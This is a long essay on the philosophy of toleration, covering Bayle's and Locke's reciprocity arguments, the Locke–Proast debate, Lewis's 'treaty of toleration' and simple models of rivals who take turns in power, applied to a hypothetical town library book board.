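Barrett and Schmidt avoid the contradiction by weakening statement 1 to the claim that there is a strong reason not to enforce views that reasonable people reject. Applied to itself, the weaker principle gives only a strong reason not to enforce it, which other reasons can outweigh. They also allow for uncertainty about the principle itself. Someone who thinks it has a 30% chance of being correct still has some reason to follow it, provided that following it isn't bad in itself on any plausible view. Barrett and Schmidt acknowledge that a similar problem arises at the next level, because people can be uncertain about how to act under moral uncertainty, and they refer to several proposed solutions.

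The simplest reply is to admit that the rule is a moral view and that somebody must enforce it. Every town has some arrangement that determines who may enforce what, even if it lets the winners of the last election do as they please. So the town cannot avoid enforcing a view on this question, and can only ask which arrangement does the least harm when the people in charge are wrong. With this reply, the rule's defenders give up any claim to be neutral in the dispute between Hill and River. Their case also comes to depend on a comparison of harms, the fourth premise of the original argument, which a confident opponent can dispute like any other moral claim.

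Enforcing the rule gives someone the power to decide which laws count as one side's morality. Suppose a court decides this and the council appoints its judges. While Hill is in office, it could choose judges who find River's laws sectarian and its own neutral, and River could later do the same. The transfer argument therefore applies to a power to stop enforcement as well as to a power to enforce. The danger is smaller if the rule leaves little to interpretation. A rule that the council may not appoint a board to remove books gives a judge much less discretion than a rule that the council may not impose one side's values. But a narrow rule is easier to get around, as the leftover policy in Huntington Beach suggests.

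The transfer argument gives Hill a reason to accept the rule even if Hill rejects it as a moral principle. A Hill councillor who thinks Barry, Nagel and Rawls are all mistaken can still support a ban on book boards, because River will win some elections and Hill would rather not face River's board. This avoids the charge that the rule imposes a liberal morality on Hill, since Hill accepts the rule for Hill's own reasons. Those reasons weaken as Hill becomes more confident of staying in office.

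## The reciprocity argument of Bayle and Locke

In sixteenth-century Europe, rival churches held power in different places at the same time, rather than taking turns in office as Hill and River do. Whatever one church did to heretics in its own territory, the others could do to its members in theirs.

Michael Servetus, a Spanish physician, denied the Trinity and rejected infant baptism. In 1553 Catholic inquisitors at Vienne, in France, arrested him, partly on evidence from Geneva, and burned him in effigy after he escaped. That August he stopped in Geneva, a Protestant city, where people recognised him. John Calvin, the city's leading minister, supplied the charges, and the council had Servetus burned alive on 27 October, although Calvin had asked for a beheading. Earlier that year the Catholic authorities in Lyon burned five young Protestants who had studied in Lausanne.

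In 1554 Sebastian Castellio, a scholar in Basel who had once run Calvin's school, published, under a false name, a collection of writings against killing heretics. He wrote that he had looked into what a heretic was and found only that people use the word for those who disagree with them. A true believer in one town was a heretic in the next, he argued, so a traveller needed as many faiths as currencies. In a later reply to Calvin, he wrote that killing a man is not defending a doctrine, only killing a man. The reply was not printed until 1612.

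Calvin defended the execution of Servetus in print. He knew the complaint that it gave Catholic rulers an excuse to burn Protestants. He answered that Catholics who killed Protestants were attacking the truth, and that their abuse of the power to punish was no reason for godly rulers to give it up. In his view, Protestants could punish heretics and Catholics could not, because Protestants were right. Replying that Catholics say the same would not help, since he would answer that they are mistaken. To persuade him, an argument would have to work even if he was right about the Trinity.

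### Bayle's five steps

Pierre Bayle, a Huguenot (French Protestant) philosopher living in Rotterdam, made such an argument while Catholics were persecuting his church. In 1685 Louis XIV revoked the Edict of Nantes, which had guaranteed French Protestants some freedom, and Bayle's brother Jacob, a minister, died in prison. Catholic writers justified forced conversion with a parable in Luke's Gospel, in which the host of a feast tells a servant to compel reluctant guests to come in. Bayle's *Philosophical Commentary* (1686) is a book-length attack on that reading.

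Bayle assumes for the sake of argument that his opponents have read the verse correctly, and then draws out what follows. Solère (2016), in *The Coherence of Bayle's Theory of Toleration*, reconstructs the reasoning, which he calls the reciprocity argument, in steps like these:

1. Suppose God ordered people to force conversions by persecution.
2. The purpose of the order is to protect the true church and help it grow.
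3. Every sect believes that it is the true church.
4. So every sect will persecute all the others, including whichever one really is the true church.
5. So the order may destroy the church that God meant it to protect.

God would have foreseen this result, so God cannot have given the order.

Catholics can accept the argument without doubting Catholicism, because step 3 concerns only what other sects believe about themselves. Calvin could have accepted that step too. In this respect the argument resembles the transfer argument, but it doesn't require power to change hands, because the sects already rule different countries.

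The two arguments also differ in who is choosing. In Bayle's argument God lays down one rule for everybody, whereas Hill's council legislates only for its own town. A French king might think that his treatment of Protestants has no effect on how the English treat Catholics, and he might sometimes be right. So Bayle's argument is strongest against the general principle that whoever has the truth may enforce it, and weaker against a single ruler who makes no claim about what others may do.

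### "Only the truth has the right"

Bayle's opponents used a Catholic version of Calvin's answer. They said God gave the order to the true church alone, and heretics who act on it usurp the church's right. Bayle was indignant that this made the same act a virtue when the orthodox did it to heretics and a crime when heretics did it to them.

Step 4 predicts what the sects will do whether or not they have the right to do it. The objection still matters, because a defender of persecution can use it to blame the heretics and not the order, much as a forged prescription is no argument against letting doctors prescribe. Bayle therefore has to show that the heretics would be obeying the order.

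Bayle relies on a theory of conscience, which he defines as a person's judgement that an action is right or wrong, and so that God commands or forbids it. In his view, people who act against that judgement choose to disobey what they believe is God's order, so they show the same contempt for God whether or not the judgement is correct. As Solère points out, Thomas Aquinas had already taught that a mistaken conscience binds, and by Bayle's time the view was widespread among Catholic theologians, so his opponents could not easily reject it.

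Bayle had illustrated the idea in a letter of 1685, which Hickson (2025), in *Racionalismo, ceticismo e a coerência do Commentaire Philosophique de Bayle*, treats as the key to the later book. A master leaves on a long journey and tells his servant to admit only visitors whose certificates bear a certain mark. The servant must admit a visitor whose forged certificate convinces him, and must turn away even the master's own son if the son's certificate does not. In this analogy, God is the master and everyone is a servant.

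Under this theory, heretics who believed that God had ordered persecution would have the same duty to persecute as the orthodox, and could rightly use the same means.

The opponents could still say that heretics are to blame for their false doctrines, and so for everything they do because of them. Bayle replied that people can be wrong about the Trinity, or about whether bread becomes the body of Christ, through no fault of their own. Reason cannot settle such matters, and a serious person may study them for years and still be wrong. Theologians already accepted that ignorance excuses people who could not have overcome it. So if God had ordered persecution, honest heretics would be doing a good deed by destroying the true church, which is absurd.

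### The sincere persecutor

This defence seems to undermine Bayle's conclusion. Bayle believed that God never ordered persecution, but a zealot may sincerely think otherwise. If a mistaken conscience binds, that zealot ought to persecute, so Bayle's case for toleration would require sincere persecutors to continue. Pierre Jurieu, a fellow Protestant exile, attacked Bayle on this point in 1687, and many modern scholars have thought the difficulty fatal.

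Solère thinks it rests on a confusion. Bayle holds that people must follow their conscience, but not that following it is enough to make an action good. The action must also be good in itself. From best to worst, Bayle ranks what people do as follows:

1. a good action that their conscience approves
2. a bad action that their conscience approves
3. a good action that their conscience condemns
4. a bad action that their conscience condemns

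Bayle argued that persecution is bad in itself because it pushes its victims to act against their consciences. A zealot who persecutes does wrong, but he would do worse to hold back while believing that God wanted him to act. Bayle accepted the unpleasant consequence that committing a murder out of conscience is a lesser sin than refraining from one that conscience demands.

Bayle thinks it is fair to blame the zealot, even though he does wrong whichever way he turns, because he got into this position by his own fault. Reason cannot settle the doctrine of the Trinity, but it can show anyone that forcing consciences is wrong, so only neglect or passion explains the zealot's mistake. To judge whether a practice is just, Bayle proposed that people set aside their own interests and the customs of their country, and ask whether they would think it just if someone proposed to introduce it where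 it was unknown. In the meantime, the ruler may use force against the zealot to protect other people, but not to change his beliefs.

Solère's reading makes Bayle consistent, but only if anyone who pays attention can see that persecution is wrong. Solère acknowledges that most people in Bayle's day thought forced conversion was right. Bayle granted that if a town taught its children that God wanted them to kill the people of another town, the children would believe it. He added that other teachers could correct them, but this doesn't help someone who never meets such a teacher.

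Hickson takes a middle position between scholars who think Bayle contradicted himself and those, like Solère, who think the problem is an illusion. In Hickson's view, the sincere persecutor has a right and a duty to persecute, and Bayle knew it. Bayle does not contradict himself, because he answers different questions in the two parts of the book. In the first he asks what God could command, and concludes that persecution is ruled out. In the second he asks what individuals must do given their beliefs, and concludes that they must follow their consciences.

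Hickson relies on Bayle's remark in the 1685 letter that errors held in good faith have the same claim on conscience as the truth, even if people adopted them too hastily. God may one day punish their haste, but it does not cancel that claim. Hickson also doubts that Bayle thought actions were good or bad apart from the will behind them. In one of Bayle's examples, a man mistakes an honest beggar for a rogue and speaks harshly to him. Bayle says the man's sin is his haste to judge by appearances.

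The two readings lead to much the same policy, since the ruler stops the zealot on both. On Hickson's reading, however, the ruler overrides a genuine right to protect everyone else's. This version seems more useful for the case against enforcement, because it does not assume that every persecutor is lazy or vicious. It also shows how much depends on the ruler. If the ruler was the fanatic, Bayle's only advice was to go into exile or endure the persecution.

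Predicting what River will do with a book board doesn't require settling this dispute, because the prediction assumes only that River's voters are sincere, not that their sincerity gives them a right.

### Locke's version

John Locke wrote his *Letter Concerning Toleration* in exile in Holland about the time Bayle was working on his book, and published it in 1689. According to Stanton's *Locke and the politics and theology of toleration* (2006), nearly everyone in England then believed that the magistrate (the ruler or government) had the right and duty to establish the true religion and punish those who refused to conform. Locke's main argument is that saving souls is not the state's business. He argues that the state exists to protect people's lives, liberty, health and possessions, and that its only tool is force, which cannot make anyone believe anything. Goldie notes in *Locke on Religious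 Toleration* that Locke does not discuss the command to "compel" that occupied Bayle.

Locke also argues from reciprocity. He imagines two Christian churches in Constantinople, one Arminian and one Calvinist, each wanting to take away the other's property and liberty while the Turks stand by and laugh. Saying that the right to do so belongs to the orthodox church settles nothing, because "every church is orthodox to itself" and no judge on earth can decide between them.

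Locke then asks what power anyone could give the magistrate to suppress an idolatrous church that another magistrate could not use "to the ruin of an orthodox one". If the rulers of Geneva may use violence to stamp out a religion they think idolatrous, rulers in a neighbouring country may do the same to the Protestants, and rulers in India to the Christians. The danger was also visible in England, where the clergy had changed their articles of faith to suit Henry VIII, Edward VI, Mary and Elizabeth in turn. Locke also observes that the fiercest enemies of heresy preach toleration wherever they lack the power to persecute, so a weak church's promises are poor evidence of what it would do if it were strong.

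Even if penalties could change people's minds, Locke thought, they would not save more souls, because rulers disagree about religion as much as they do about everything else, and at most one country's religion would be right. Some algebra shows when this holds. Let r be the share of rulers who have the true religion, s the share of people who would find it if left alone, and f the share who conform to whatever their ruler enforces, and assume that all countries are the same size. Under enforcement, the share of people in the true religion is

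r × f + (1 − f) × s,

which is greater than s only if r is greater than s. Suppose one ruler in ten has the true religion, three people in ten would find it for themselves, and nine in ten conform. Enforcement then cuts the number of people in the true religion from 30% to 12%. The degree of conformity affects only the size of the loss. For enforcement to help, rulers must be better judges of religion than their subjects, and Locke saw no reason to think so. Princes are born superior to other people in power, he wrote, but equal in nature.

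Locke thinks this reasoning still allows us to trust governments with some matters, because some mistakes can be compensated. If a prince orders him to become a merchant and the business fails, the prince can pay for the loss, but nobody can compensate him after death for following the prince's religion if it is false.

### Proast and the magistrate who is right

Jonas Proast, an Oxford clergyman, published the most searching reply to Locke, *The Argument of the Letter Concerning Toleration, Briefly Consider'd and Answer'd* (1690). He agreed that force cannot convince anyone. But he argued that most people take their religion from their upbringing or from those they admire, and then refuse to listen to anything against it. Moderate penalties, he thought, could make them consider arguments they would otherwise ignore. He rejected burning, torture and confiscation because such cruelty turns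 victims and onlookers against the religion that uses it.

Proast also answered the reciprocity argument. He argued that the magistrate's power is to bring people "not to his own, but to the true Religion", so it gives no licence to a ruler whose religion is false. If such a ruler misuses the power, Proast thought, little harm follows, because the subjects will examine the question, find that the truth is not on the ruler's side and suffer only some "tolerable Inconveniences". Proast in effect denied that enforcing an error does more harm than leaving a truth unenforced.

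The argument between them lasted until Locke's death in 1704, and the 1823 *Works of Locke* prints his three further letters. In the second letter, of 1690, Locke objected that penalties on all dissenters could not be aimed at people who had failed to consider their religion, since some dissenters had considered it carefully and some members of the national church had not. He compared punishing dissenters to make them think to punishing stammerers to make them stop swearing. He added that if people need penalties to make them examine their religion, the ruler is in the greatest danger of error, because nobody punishes him.

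Locke also doubted that the penalties would stay moderate. Proast had written that those who refuse to submit to lesser penalties must in the end fall under the sword, and Locke took this as an admission of where the policy led.

In the third letter, of 1692, he set out to show that Proast could not confine the power to rulers of the true religion. His reasoning runs:

1. Suppose the magistrate has a duty to use force to promote the true religion.
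2. He must be able to carry out the duty, so he needs some way to tell which religion is true.
3. He cannot know this strictly speaking, because Christianity rests on past events, such as the resurrection of Jesus, that nobody can demonstrate.
4. So he can only go by what he believes.
5. Every magistrate believes that his own religion is true.
6. So every magistrate will be obliged to use force for his own religion.

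Louis XIV, who sincerely believed in his priests, would then have as much right to send in his dragoons as any English king had to enforce the Church of England. To support the last step, Locke quoted John Sharp, the Archbishop of York, who held that acting against one's own judgement is always a sin, even when that judgement is mistaken. Bayle held the same principle about conscience.

Proast replied twelve years later in *A Second Letter to the Author of the Three Letters for Toleration* (1704). He insisted that nobody has any right to use force for a false religion, "how much soever he may persuade himself that it is the true". In his view, the duty to use force falls only on magistrates who believe on just and sufficient grounds, which only the true religion has. He added that people can have a full assurance of the true religion, short of demonstration but stronger than mere opinion,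 that they can never have of a false one.

Locke died before finishing his reply, but he had reached the main question, which was who should judge whether a magistrate's grounds for belief are sufficient. If each magistrate judges for himself, they will all qualify, since nobody believes something on grounds he thinks inadequate. If Proast is the judge, Locke wrote, he should tell the magistrates of the world where to find him. Locke said he would prefer Proast to the pope, though the pope at least claimed to be infallible in support of his right to judge.

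Strictly, though, Proast's position is consistent. A duty to convict the guilty does not include convicting innocent people whom a jury believes guilty, and a ruler who sincerely enforces a false religion may likewise be failing in his duty. Locke does establish that rulers can follow Proast's rule only by following their own beliefs. Anyone who recommends the rule to rulers in general must therefore accept how all of them will apply it. People accept this with juries because trials produce evidence that both sides can test, and because most people think juries convict the guilty much more often than the innocent. Neither condition holds for rulers judging between churches.

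A believer might still accept the rule if the stakes were high enough. In *Locke on Religious Toleration*, Curley (2022) argues that Locke's Christianity made it hard for him to answer the strongest religious case for coercion, which descends from Augustine. Curley finds it surprising that the arguments of the *Letter* persuaded so many people. He sees more promise in the *Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, where Locke held that people should be no more confident of a revelation than their evidence that it came from God allows, and that the strength of a conviction is not evidence. This is closer to the error argument, and it would have unsettled Proast's full assurance more than further argument about who should judge.

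### Whom Locke would not tolerate

Locke's *Letter* also lists people whom the magistrate should not tolerate. They include those who teach that promises to heretics do not count or that an excommunicated king loses his crown, and those who will not accept the duty of tolerating others in religion. Locke also excludes any church whose members owe obedience to a foreign prince. His example is a Muslim in a Christian country who obeys the Mufti of Constantinople, but his readers would have thought of the pope. Finally, he excludes atheists because he thought promises and oaths do not bind them.

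Locke excluded these people because he thought they were dangerous, not because he thought they were mistaken. He thought a Roman Catholic who believes that bread is the body of Christ does no injury to his neighbour. So the exclusions do not strictly contradict his argument, but they all depend on the magistrate's prediction of how a group will behave. Locke's question about idolatrous churches applies here too, since a ruler like Marcus Aurelius could use a power to suppress dangerous atheists against Christians, whom the Romans called atheists.

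Locke was wrong to predict that atheists would not keep their promises. Millions of people in Sweden and the Czech Republic do not believe in God, and they keep their contracts about as well as anyone else. Bayle had already argued that a society of atheists could live decently, though he did not think atheists could plead conscience against the law. Parliament's Toleration Act of 1689 left out Catholics and anyone who denied the Trinity, so it would not have protected Servetus.

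Locke's toleration had another limit, which matters more for the book board. *Toleration and Relativism* (1997) explains that it covered rival views of salvation but not of the good. In his second letter Locke wanted magistrates to act "severely and impartially" against vice while leaving people to their consciences in matters of faith. He believed people could in principle prove moral truths, much as they prove mathematical ones. Bayle also thought reason made moral truths available to everyone, and that honest people could be blamelessly wrong only about matters such as the Trinity. Neither offered the reciprocity argument as a reason to stop enforcing morality.

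Most of the argument applies to morality anyway. Everyone is orthodox to himself about abortion or frank books as much as about baptism, and Bayle's third step is as true of political factions as of sects. Many educated and well-meaning people supported eugenics, which gives reason to doubt that moral truth is as plain as Bayle and Locke supposed. But anyone who extends the argument to morality gives up Bayle's reply to the sincere persecutor, as Solère reads it. If honest people can be wrong about morality, they can also be wrong about whether to enforce it, and a Hill councillor who sincerely believes that removing the books is a duty need not be careless or cruel.

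## Toleration as a treaty between rivals

The philosopher David Lewis, in *Mill and milquetoast* (1989), argued that Mill's defence of free opinion would not stop a sincere persecutor, but that a bargain might.

### Why the Inquisitor is unmoved

Lewis thought Mill followed an unstated rule, which Lewis called neutralism. Under this rule, a defender of toleration offers both sides of a dispute the same list of benefits and assumes nothing that either side denies. Lewis's list starts with Mill's four reasons for not silencing an opinion and adds others, some also from *On Liberty*. For example, people develop by thinking and choosing for themselves, and later thinkers may make something useful out of today's errors. Censorship also insults the people it is meant to protect, and it requires dungeons and secret police, which a tyrant could take over.

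Lewis then imagined an Inquisitor who accepts every item. This Inquisitor hates cruelty, wants people to flourish in the way Mill did, and admits that he may be wrong. But he believes that heresy leads to eternal damnation, and next to that the whole list is trivial. He would give a quotation from Mill no more weight than a complaint about the cost of dungeons. He agrees with Locke that force cannot save heretics, but he wants to protect the people who have not met heresy yet.

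Mill's point about infallibility doesn't give the Inquisitor a reason to stop either. As Lewis read it, people may act on a belief once it has survived free discussion, so the Inquisitor could debate with the heretics for a while, remain unconvinced and then burn them. Lewis's reading is a little unfair to Mill, who thought people should remain free to contradict a belief for as long as anyone acts on it. But the Inquisitor can answer that no amount of further discussion is worth losing a soul.

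Lewis expected the same difficulty among his own readers. He predicted that in many pairs of them, one would hold an opinion that the other found profoundly dangerous, perhaps about abortion, nuclear deterrence or addictive drugs. The stakes in these disputes are finite but large enough to outweigh the neutral list. The list would satisfy Caspar Milquetoast, a timid cartoon character. Lewis imagined him ignoring all his own controversial beliefs when deciding what to tolerate, to avoid arguments about them.

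### The terms of the treaty

Suppose the Inquisitor's party and the heretics are about equally strong. Each side's first choice is to suppress the other and remain free itself, and its last choice is to tolerate a rival that is suppressing it. Neither side will accept its last choice, so neither can get its first. The remaining options are mutual toleration and a fight that either side might lose.

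Some invented figures show how the Inquisitor might choose. He thinks victory would save 80 people in every hundred, toleration 50 and defeat only 5. If his chance of winning is w, a fight saves on average

80w + 5(1 − w),

which is less than 50 unless w is above 60%. The heretics, with the same figures for their own creed, will also keep the peace unless they have a better than 60% chance. If both sides agree about the odds, the peace holds as long as the Inquisitor's chance is between 40% and 60%. Confidence in persuasion widens the range. If each side expects to win over 65 people in a hundred under toleration, neither will fight with less than an 80% chance, although at least one side will be disappointed.

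Lewis called such an arrangement a treaty of toleration, whether the sides negotiate it or drift into it. Each side tolerates the other on condition that the other does the same, and neither can do better while the other keeps to this policy. War is also stable in this sense, so two sides that would both prefer toleration may still fail to reach it. The case for the treaty isn't neutral, because the Inquisitor accepts it to protect orthodoxy and the heretics accept it to protect heresy. The main benefit to each side is therefore the main drawback for the other.

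A treaty helps with a gap in the transfer argument, which gives Hill no reason to hold back if River would create a book board anyway. Under a treaty, River's restraint depends on Hill's, so Hill gains something by holding back. Lewis mentioned the transfer argument only in a footnote. The neutral list could include the danger that a tyrant would take over the secret police, because everyone would regret that, but not the danger that the police would serve a rival creed, because the rival would be pleased. A Hill councillor judging from Hill's point of view can count the second danger in full.

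Lewis saw that people who care only about results will break their word if they can win by doing so, and that the treaty can work without trust only if neither side can secretly prepare to break it. A board that meets in public is easier to watch than a librarian who quietly stops ordering the books that River likes. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reasons to Be Nice to Other Value Systems* (2014) advises groups with opposed values to help each other when doing so takes little sacrifice, and to stop if the other side will not cooperate. It warns that a large organisation's concession is hard to verify, since the organisation may have planned the change anyway.

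Lewis thought there was a practical reason for the treaty to cover everyone, even the weak, who have nothing to offer in return, and the fanatically intolerant, who will not keep it. Real societies have many factions, which grow, split and change allies, and nobody can keep track of which ones are worth a treaty at any moment. One simple treaty is easier to keep. Each exception gives people a way to disguise a breach, for instance by claiming that a speech against conscription is like falsely shouting fire in a theatre. Justice Holmes made that comparison in 1919, a few months before his dissent in *Abrams*, when he upheld the convictions of people who had sent leaflets to drafted men.

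Lewis thought people would eventually keep the treaty out of habit and stop asking whether their neighbours' opinions were dangerous enough to suppress. Méndez Pinto (2024), in *Tolerancia lewisiana*, describes this kind of toleration as closer to a practice than to a virtue. People need not value tolerance for itself, as long as they want to be tolerant after considering all the consequences.

The argument from simplicity gives a reason to tolerate weak factions mainly because they may become strong or join an alliance. It gives much less reason to tolerate people who belong to no faction and never will. For example, nobody in Virginia had reason to fear that Carrie Buck would gain political power. Lewis also noticed that his reasoning could support a less attractive treaty, under which each side agrees to stop trying to convert the other's members.

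### Weapons that serve any cause

Lewis ended by asking people who want to withdraw toleration, "are you sure it will be you that carries the biggest stick?" The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander made a related point in 2017, in Slate Star Codex's *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons*, about symmetric weapons, which work as well for people who are wrong as for people who are right. Violence is symmetric because bad people can punch as hard as good people. Rhetoric is too, since both Martin Luther King and Hitler could move a crowd. Health officials can make a gripping documentary about lung cancer, but tobacco companies can make one just as gripping. A side that relies on such weapons will win about half the time, by luck.

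Alexander called reasoned debate an asymmetric weapon, because under good conditions the side that is right will have better evidence. He admitted that debate is slow and works only on people who will talk in good faith. He would also use symmetric weapons against opponents who were using them, but did not think they could settle anything for long.

He illustrated this with a story about Sally, a psychiatrist whose patient believes that he is the psychiatrist and she is the patient. The patient is an important politician who might be able to have her committed, so she proposes that they both take the medicine. He agrees, thinking it will cure her. The medicine works, and in half of such cases Sally is the one who recovers. Lewis's treaty protects both sides from each other but, unlike this bargain, does nothing to correct whichever of them is wrong.

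A book board is close to a pure symmetric weapon, because it removes whatever most of its members vote to remove. A board that had to publish its evidence and answer objections would be slightly less symmetric. But debate does not always favour the truth. Alexander had second thoughts in *Asymmetric Weapons Gone Bad* on Slate Star Codex, where he suggested that on some questions people may get further from the truth the more they study and argue, at least up to a point. He thinks that higher pay for members of Congress would repay its cost many times over, but that anyone defending it on television would lose to an opponent who mentioned poor single mothers. He also cited the British intellectuals who supported socialism around 1900, before anyone had worked out the best arguments against it. Eugenics would have been a less contentious example, since it also had many educated supporters.

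### A model of shared power

A simple model combines the error and transfer arguments. It is an illustration with invented figures and is not taken from Lewis or Alexander. Two sides hold contradictory moral views, so one of them is right. Let p be the chance that your side holds the power at any given time and q the chance that your side is right. (In the earlier sums about the book board, these letters stood the other way round.) The power enforces the right view if your side holds it and is right, or if the other side holds it and you are wrong. The chance of this is

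r = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

G is again the gain from an enforced truth, and H is the harm from an enforced error. The power is worth having if rG is greater than (1 − r)H. If G is 10 and H is 15, r has to be above 60%.

If Hill expects to hold the book board 60% of the time and is 80% likely to be right, then r is 0.48 + 0.08, or 56%, and the board is worth 5.6 − 6.6 = −1.0 to Hill. The table gives the same calculation for other cases.

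| Chance of holding the power (p) | 60% likely to be right | 80% likely to be right | Certain to be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | −3.0 | −4.0 | −5.0 |
| 50% | −2.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| 60% | −2.0 | −1.0 | 0 |
| 90% | −0.5 | +3.5 | +7.5 |

If Hill holds the board 60% of the time, it only breaks even if it is certain to be right. As long as p and q are both at least a half, r can't be higher than the smaller of the two, so more confidence cannot make up for an insecure hold on office. If the sides take equal turns, Hill's chance of being right makes no difference. If a side expects to be out of office most of the time, being surer of its views gives it more reason to oppose the power, because it expects errors to be enforced more often.

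If River also thinks it is 80% likely to be right, and expects to control the board 40% of the time, the board is worth −4.0 to River. Both sides then have reason to do without a board, even though each thinks the other is probably wrong about books.

The model assumes that being right does not help a side win power. If public debate were good enough that the right side won 70% of the time, r would be 70% and the board would be worth +2.5 to everyone. Strong confidence in debate is therefore a reason to create the enforcement power as well as to rely on persuasion. But Hill's and River's lists may both be bad, and that possibility makes r lower than the formula allows.

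Much depends on H being larger than G. One defence of this assumption counts the people whose behaviour changes. Suppose that, of 25 families, 15 would choose their children's books well and 10 would choose badly. Enforcing the right view corrects the choices of the 10, and enforcing the wrong one spoils the choices of the 15. On this count, H is larger than G whenever most people would choose well for themselves, and the power is worth having only if its holders are right more often than the families are. Locke reached the same condition by comparing rulers with their subjects. Enforced errors are also harder to discover, as Mill argued.

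A Hill councillor might reply that a harmful book does a child lasting damage, whereas a child who misses a good novel can read another. If that makes G 15 and H 10, the board is worth +2.5 to Hill even if River controls it half the time. River may feel the same about novels that demean minorities. Both sides would then welcome the board and prefer the town's smaller library to the old one. This reply is plausible if the board can only remove books, but much less so if it can also dismiss librarians or decide what children must read, since River could then do far more damage by Hill's standards.

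Counting families also gives a different answer when people are choosing for someone else. When Parliament left mill owners alone, few of them chose what was good for the children they employed, so a law enforcing the right view could do a great deal of good. H is probably larger than G for choices that mostly affect the chooser, and often smaller for choices that injure other people. This is close to Mill's harm principle, and it leaves unresolved the dispute about who counts as injured.

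### When parties in office hold back

Economists and political scientists have studied when rivals who take turns in office restrain themselves without being forced to. In *A Theory of Political Compromise*, Dixit, Grossman and Gul imagine a fixed sum to be split between two parties in every period. The party in power chooses the split, and the parties' strength changes at random over time. The party in power may still leave something for its rival, expecting the rival to do the same later.

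A simplified case shows why rivals can both gain from restraint. Two parties each win half of all elections, and the winner divides a budget of 100. Each party values its share at the square root of the amount, so 100 is worth 10 to it and 50 is worth about 7.1. If winners take everything, each party averages 5 a term. If winners split the money evenly, each gets 7.1 every term. A winner who breaks this custom gains 2.9 at once but loses an average of 2.1 in every later term, because the parties go back to taking everything when they win. The custom will therefore last as long as each party cares about the next term at least 59% as much as the present one.

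Stephenson (2003) identifies similar conditions in *When the Devil Turns …*, explaining that politicians put up with independent courts that can overrule them because courts allow competing parties to enforce mutual restraint. The arrangement lasts only if elections are competitive enough, the courts' doctrines are moderate enough, and the parties look ahead and dislike risk. The budget example shows why the dislike of risk matters. If 100 were worth exactly twice as much as 50 to a party, taking everything half the time would be as good as taking half every time, and the party would gain nothing from compromise. Moderation matters because River would have little reason to obey a court that ruled strongly in Hill's favour.

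Formal rules can weaken this kind of restraint. In *The dynamics of political compromise* (2000), Dixit and colleagues found that requiring a supermajority for important decisions can lead to less compromise. This is likely because a party that the rules protect when it is out of office has less to fear from losing, and so less reason to be generous while in office. They also found that a party's share depends on its past as well as its present strength, in particular on whether it has been stronger at some point since it last came to power.

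Restraint is also harder when a government can bind the next one. *Political Competition and the Limits of Political Compromise* models parties that are tempted to overspend in office. Close competition helps them agree on moderate spending, unless the government can borrow. If it can, close competition may make the compromise impossible to sustain, since a party likely to lose soon can spend its successor's money now. Similarly, if Hill can appoint book board members for twenty years, fear of losing the next election could become a reason to appoint them quickly.

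*Democracy by Deterrence* (Helmke, Kroeger and Paine, 2021) studies parties that could bend the rules of elections in their own favour. Each holds back because the other could retaliate, and the law determines how far each could go. This works when the legal limits are about the same for both. If one party could gain much more than the other, it has less to fear from retaliation, and restraint breaks down.

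They argue that this has happened in the United States. Courts there allow a good deal of gerrymandering, the drawing of electoral districts to favour one party. Democratic voters are concentrated in cities, so Republicans can pack them into a few districts. Laws requiring voters to show photo identification also fall more heavily on poorer and minority voters, who mostly support Democrats. According to the University of Rochester's *Why don’t all politicians resort to antidemocratic tactics to stay in power?*, the researchers thought the Democrats largely powerless to retaliate. That was too strong, because when Texas Republicans redrew their state's congressional districts in 2025, California's voters responded by approving a map that favoured Democrats, though the prospect of retaliation had not deterred Texas.

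The wording of a law can make the threat of retaliation just as uneven in a town. If state law let library boards remove sexually explicit books but not demeaning ones, only Hill could use the board to remove the books it objects to. Even if River took over the board, it would have no way to retaliate.

### A side that expects never to lose

Lewis accepted that his argument fails if one side can win outright. An Inquisitor who could win would think it wrong to show restraint, and by his own standards he would be correct. In the model, Hill should also build the board if it has a 90% chance of holding it and an 80% chance of being right. In the budget example, a party becomes less willing to share as it becomes more secure. At even odds, each party would do best under a rule that leaves the loser half of the budget. A party that expects to win 60% of elections would prefer to leave the loser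 31%, and one that expects to win 90% would prefer to leave about 1%.

Secure parties often overlook how long a power lasts. Suppose the board lasts for ten terms, and Hill is certain to win the next two elections but has a 50% chance of winning each one after that. Hill will control the board for six terms on average, so its p is 60%. Even if Hill is certainly right, the board will at best break even for it.

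People also tend to expect others to come round to their opinions, as experiments by Rogers and colleagues showed. If Hill is 80% likely to be right and thinks its p is 90% when p is really 60%, it will expect a gain of 3.5 from the board and get a loss of 1.0. Pointing this out may persuade some confident factions, but the argument is about forecasting errors, so a faction with good evidence of a lasting majority can reject it.

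Some majorities are lasting, and the treaty gives them no reason to tolerate a small minority except that alliances sometimes shift unexpectedly. Defenders of such a minority have to rely instead on the error argument or on a moral principle about how majorities should treat people.

### From truce to principle

Green (2006), in *Lewis, Mill, and Milquetoast*, classes Lewis's treaty as a version of what John Rawls called a mere modus vivendi, a truce that each side keeps because it serves that side's interests. Rawls (1987), in *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, argued that even a well-designed constitution could not make a society stable on this basis, because such a truce depends on a lucky combination of circumstances. For example, if Hill's chance of holding the board rises from 60% to 90%, its reason for restraint disappears.

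Rawls hoped for an overlapping consensus, in which people of different religions and philosophies support the same political principles, each for their own moral reasons. A Catholic might support toleration because faith must be free, and an atheist because people should run their own lives. Lewis's Inquisitor and heretics also have different reasons for accepting toleration, but their reasons, unlike those of Rawls's citizens, change with the odds of winning.

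Basu (2021) argues in *Cooperative Capacities of the Rational* that Rawls underestimated how well self-interest can sustain democracy. Rawls objected that people who support democracy only for their own advantage will not reliably restrain themselves or cooperate with others, and will abandon it when their power grows. Basu replies that this is a claim about how people behave, and that formal models of democracy contradict it. In these models, a party that loses an election may accept the result because it has better prospects in future elections than in a fight. Citizens may also make some sacrifice to defend the system because they benefit from its survival. A truce can therefore survive changes in power under certain conditions, but Rawls's worry remains for a society that does not meet them or stops meeting them.

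*Establishing Toleration* (Dees, 1999) examines a truce that failed. Henri IV of France issued the Edict of Nantes in 1598, after almost forty years of religious war. It let the Huguenots (French Protestants) worship in most places where they were established and keep armed garrisons at the Crown's expense. Catholics and Huguenots did not trust each other, but both more or less trusted Henri to punish whoever broke the peace, since he had led the Protestants until he became a Catholic in 1593. A Catholic fanatic assassinated him in 1610. By 1615 many Huguenots believed the new government would let Catholics attack them, so it seemed safer to strike first. They rebelled, and by 1629 they had lost their garrisons. Louis XIV outlawed their religion in 1685.

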